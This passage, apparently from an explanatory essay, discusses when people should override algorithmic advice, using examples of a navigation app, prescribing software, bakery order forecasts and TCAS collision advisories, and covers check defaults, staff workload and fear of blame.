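| Can the judge observe it? | Yes | Yes, if someone asks the patient | Only as a feeling |
| Does the advisor lack it? | Yes, if the app still recommends the road | Yes, if it relies on the record | Unclear |
| Are false alarms rare enough? | Yes | Yes, if the reaction may be severe | Unknown |
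| Is there a safe fallback? | Stop, then turn round | Pause, then usually use another drug | No, because the shop may run out of bread |
| What should the rule require? | Stopping | Pausing to check | No departure |

Under this rule, a barrier is enough reason to turn round even if it is often a false alarm. If a crash is as bad as 10,000 detours, and one barrier in 1,000 has a deadly drop behind it, driving past a barrier is on average as bad as 10 detours, while turning round means one. The rule depends on somebody putting up a barrier, though, and nobody had done so at the bridge in Hickory.

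Suppose the software recommends penicillin and the patient says it once made their throat swell. The danger is serious enough to require a pause, but people sometimes mistake a side effect for an allergy, and the alternative drug may work less well against the infection. The rule should therefore have the doctor ask, before prescribing penicillin, what happened, how soon after the dose, and whether the patient has taken it since. If the infection is too urgent for a long investigation, the doctor can choose another suitable drug in the meantime.

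The doctor should then record the patient's reaction in detail, so that the software can use this local information for the next prescription. If the doctor writes only "penicillin allergy" and the patient was never allergic, the software may raise false alarms for years.

The manager's feeling fails because nobody knows whether it predicts anything, though the chain could find out by having managers write down such feelings before each Friday. The closed office block passes all four tests because a manager can confirm the closure by telephone, the software doesn't know about it, the offices' usual order shows how much demand will fall, and the bakery can safely bake 80 loaves.

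The case of a pilot who sees another aircraft shows why all four tests are necessary. The pilot has a view from the cockpit that TCAS does not use. But the pilot may misjudge what they see, and maneuvering against the advisory could cause a collision. A rule requiring pilots to trust their eyes over TCAS would therefore be dangerous.

### Time to check and fear of blame

Pausing is often the best way to depart from advice, because a warning sign may show that the advice is unreliable without showing what to do instead. A driver who finds a barrier across the recommended route can't tell from it which other road is open. Stopping gives the driver time to find out, and if the barrier turns out to be left over from roadworks, the driver has lost only a few minutes.

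A rule that requires a check should also specify what to do if the check can't be completed. If nobody answers the office block's telephone by six, the manager still has to decide how much to bake. Head office could set the default to the recommended number when the only warning sign is a late order, and to the smaller number when a reliable customer has reported the closure. Without a default, people under pressure are likely to do whatever is quickest, which is usually to accept the number on the screen.

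Staff also need time to make the required checks. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule. Suppose an employee is expected to handle 60 cases an hour, and a new rule requires a five-minute check in 10 percent of them. The checks would take 30 minutes, leaving about half a minute for each of the other 54 cases. The rule would be hard to follow if the employer kept the 60-case target.

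Fear of blame can have the same effect. If staff must explain every override but never why they followed bad advice, following the advice is safer for them, as it was for the doctor who would rather be wrong with the AI than wrong alone. A hospital could reduce this pressure by reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations along with the overrides.

A rule to follow the advisor can protect the person who obeys it. A pilot who follows an advisory to climb against the controller's instruction now has the support of a written rule, which the Tupolev's crew did not have. The protection is incomplete because the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* still makes the pilot in command responsible for taking the action that will best avert a collision. That responsibility is consistent with the exception for the aircraft's own safety, but it would be unfair to use it as grounds for punishing a pilot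 after an accident if the pilot followed the advisory and had no sign that it was dangerous.

People who depart from advice because a rule requires it need similar protection, since most of their departures will turn out to have been unnecessary. In the barrier example, 999 of every 1,000 drivers who turn round would have been safe if they had gone on. If a delivery company reprimands these drivers for arriving late, its drivers will learn to go round barriers.
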